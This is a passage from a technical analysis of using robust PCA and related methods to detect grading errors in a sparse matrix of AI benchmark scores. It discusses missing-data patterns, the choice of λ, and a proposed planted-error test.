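Dropping thinly covered models and benchmarks doesn't help, because it still leaves only about six scores per free parameter. One of the stricter cut-offs that Zeng and Papailiopoulos list requires 20 scores per model and 12 per benchmark. It leaves 41 models and 69 benchmarks with 47.8% of cells filled, but only 1,353 scores for 216 free parameters. Their other stricter cut-offs give between 6.0 and 6.5 scores per parameter.

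### Gaps that follow a pattern

Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented, which violates the uniform-sampling assumption behind the usual guarantees. Newer models also tend to have scores on different benchmarks from older ones.

An extreme case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that only half of the scores in the first invented table are available.

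| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Agent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90 | 75 | missing | missing |
| Model B | 72 | 60 | missing | missing |
| Model C | missing | missing | 36 | 18 |
| Model D | missing | missing | 30 | 15 |

The true abilities of Models C and D are 0.6 and 0.5, and the true loadings of science and agent tasks are 60 and 30. But abilities of 1.2 and 1.0 with loadings of 30 and 15 fit all eight reported scores equally well. Model C's predicted score in mathematics is 54 with the first set of values and 108 with the second. Both sets produce a score matrix of rank 1, and the two matrices differ only in cells where nobody has reported a score.

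The proofs rule out errors in the low-rank matrix L that affect only the missing scores. They do this by assuming that scores are missing at random, so that an error in L also shows up among the reported scores. If the missing scores form blocks, the error can fall entirely inside them.

BenchPress is not split into separate groups like this, but if only a few benchmarks connect older and newer models, the scores on those benchmarks determine how the two generations compare. A grading fault on one of them could shift a whole generation relative to the other, and the fit would still look good.

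Selective reporting is a further problem. If a developer leaves out a benchmark because its model did badly, whether the score is missing depends on the score itself. Yuan and colleagues' method can handle some scores being more likely to be missing than others by giving more weight to reported scores in cells that were unlikely to be filled. But their theory assumes that scores go missing independently, and a developer may leave out a whole group of agent benchmarks at once. In practice, the method also has to estimate the probabilities from the data, which don't include the bad scores that developers chose not to publish.

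### Errors in thin rows and columns

Every model in BenchPress has at least 15 scores, with an average of 31, and every benchmark has at least 8, with an average of 19.6. We can miss a wrong score on a benchmark with few scores even if we know every model's ability exactly.

For example, suppose that eight models have scores on a new benchmark. Seven are frontier models, with abilities from 1.7 to 2.3 in steps of 0.1, and the other is an old baseline model with an ability of −1. The correct score is 70 at an ability of 2 and rises by 10 points per unit of ability. The old model should therefore score 40, but a parsing fault lowers its recorded score to 10.

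Minimizing absolute error does not leave this fault in its own cell, as it normally would. The correct line has a total error of 30 points. A line with twice the slope fits the wrong score exactly and misses each of the seven correct scores by at most 3 points, for a total of 12. Least squares also fails, showing only about 1 point of the 30-point error. Both methods fail because the old model is so far from the others that its score almost determines the slope by itself.

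Comparing the benchmark's estimated slope with those of similar benchmarks might reveal the fault, as might adding a second weak model that was graded correctly. An audit should therefore not treat a small entry in S as evidence that a score is right when few other scores help determine its fitted value. It would be sensible to report, next to each entry, how much the fitted value changes when the recorded score changes by 10 points.

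### Choosing λ

For a complete 84-by-133 matrix, λ is 0.087 under the rule of Candès and colleagues and 0.051 under Bai and Feng's. The smaller λ puts more of the matrix in S.

Neither rule accounts for missing cells, which make a large difference. The matrix Q in the optimality proof must be zero in every missing cell and at most λ in every reported one. Suppose there is one capability factor, with entries uᵢ for the models and vⱼ for the benchmarks. For PCP to recover benchmark j's full loading, λ times the sum of |uᵢ| over the models scored on that benchmark must be at least vⱼ. If the loadings are even and the abilities follow a bell curve, the benchmark needs about 1/λ scores.

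By the same argument applied to rows, PCP can place a model with m scores at most about 0.79λm standard deviations from average. The table gives the results for four values of λ. Its last column uses the earlier result that PCP puts an isolated block of equal errors in S only if the block has fewer than about 1/λ² cells.

| λ | Basis | Scores a benchmark needs | Limit for a model with 15 scores | Largest block of errors in S |
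| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.051 | Bai and Feng's rule | 20 | 0.6 standard deviations | 378 cells |
| 0.087 | Rule of Candès and colleagues | 12 | 1.0 | 133 cells |
| 0.10 | Highest value that keeps pure noise out of L | 10 | 1.2 | 100 cells |
| 0.18 | Rule of Candès and colleagues, adjusted for gaps | 6 | 2.1 | 31 cells |

With λ = 0.051, PCP would understate the loadings of any benchmark with fewer than about 20 typical scores, which is probably more than half of the benchmarks. PCP would put the rest of each correct score in S, where it would look like a grading error. With λ = 0.087, a model with 15 scores that is two standard deviations above average would appear to be only one above.

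The last row follows the pattern in Chen and colleagues, whose weight on S relative to L grows as 1/√p when cells are missing. Setting λ to 0.18 reduces the trouble caused by rows and columns with few filled cells. But if the gaps are random, sampling noise alone starts to produce factors once λ reaches 0.10. No single λ avoids both problems on a matrix this sparse.

Chen and colleagues' program has a better chance because it sets the two penalties separately, but its settings also need care. Their simulations use τ = 5σ√(n₁p), which reduces each singular value of L by about τ/p when cells are missing. With 5 points of noise, the reduction is about 600. If a typical benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the second factor explains 8% of the variance, that factor's singular value is about 450, so the program would delete it. A τ about a third as large should be enough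 to keep out the noise and would leave roughly half of the second factor. Fitting a matrix of fixed rank by minimizing absolute error avoids this shrinkage, but the user has to choose the rank.

### A test with planted errors

Researchers could settle much of this by planting known errors in the BenchPress matrix and checking which method finds them. The data and code are public, so the test would not require running any AI models.

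1. Choose some reported scores and change them, keeping every gap where it is. Changing 26 scores would corrupt 1% of the matrix, and changing 130 would corrupt 5%.
2. Draw the sizes and directions of the errors from real audits, such as the 190 pairs of original and standardised cybersecurity scores. Most large errors would then lower the score.
3. Plant the errors in several arrangements: in scattered cells, in one model's scores, in one benchmark's scores, and in a group of models and benchmarks that share grading code.
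4. Run PCP, the program of Chen and colleagues, least squares and the robust logistic model on the same corrupted matrices. For least squares, predict each score from a fit that leaves it out.
5. Compare how many planted errors each method has among its largest suspected errors, and how close its estimates are to the original scores. Report the results separately for thin and well-filled rows and columns.

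The researchers should choose λ and the other settings on one set of planted errors and measure performance on another. Otherwise the method with the most settings to adjust would have an unfair advantage.

The real matrix already contains unknown grading errors, so a method that finds one would appear to have raised a false alarm. Because this affects all the methods, it matters less for comparing them than for estimating any one method's accuracy. Repeating the test on simulated matrices, where every correct value is known, would avoid the problem and also show why a method fails.

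| Matrix | What a new failure at this stage would point to |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated, rank 2 with sampling noise, complete | Too few models and benchmarks, or too much noise |
| The same, with 2,604 scores in random cells | Too few scores |
| The same, with BenchPress's actual gaps | The pattern of the gaps |
| The real scores | Narrow skills, curvature or existing errors |

With 26 planted errors and 100 repetitions, a detection rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point if the errors were scattered independently. Errors planted in groups would need more repetitions, because a method tends to find or miss a whole group.

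PCP should do best on scattered errors. If it can't beat least squares on those, with the real gaps in place, there is little reason to use it on this matrix. If it beats least squares on scattered errors but not on grouped ones, its value depends on how often real faults come in groups, and the cybersecurity audit suggests that they often do. Auditors could also use the test to choose λ for a new matrix, by planting errors in it before looking for the real ones.
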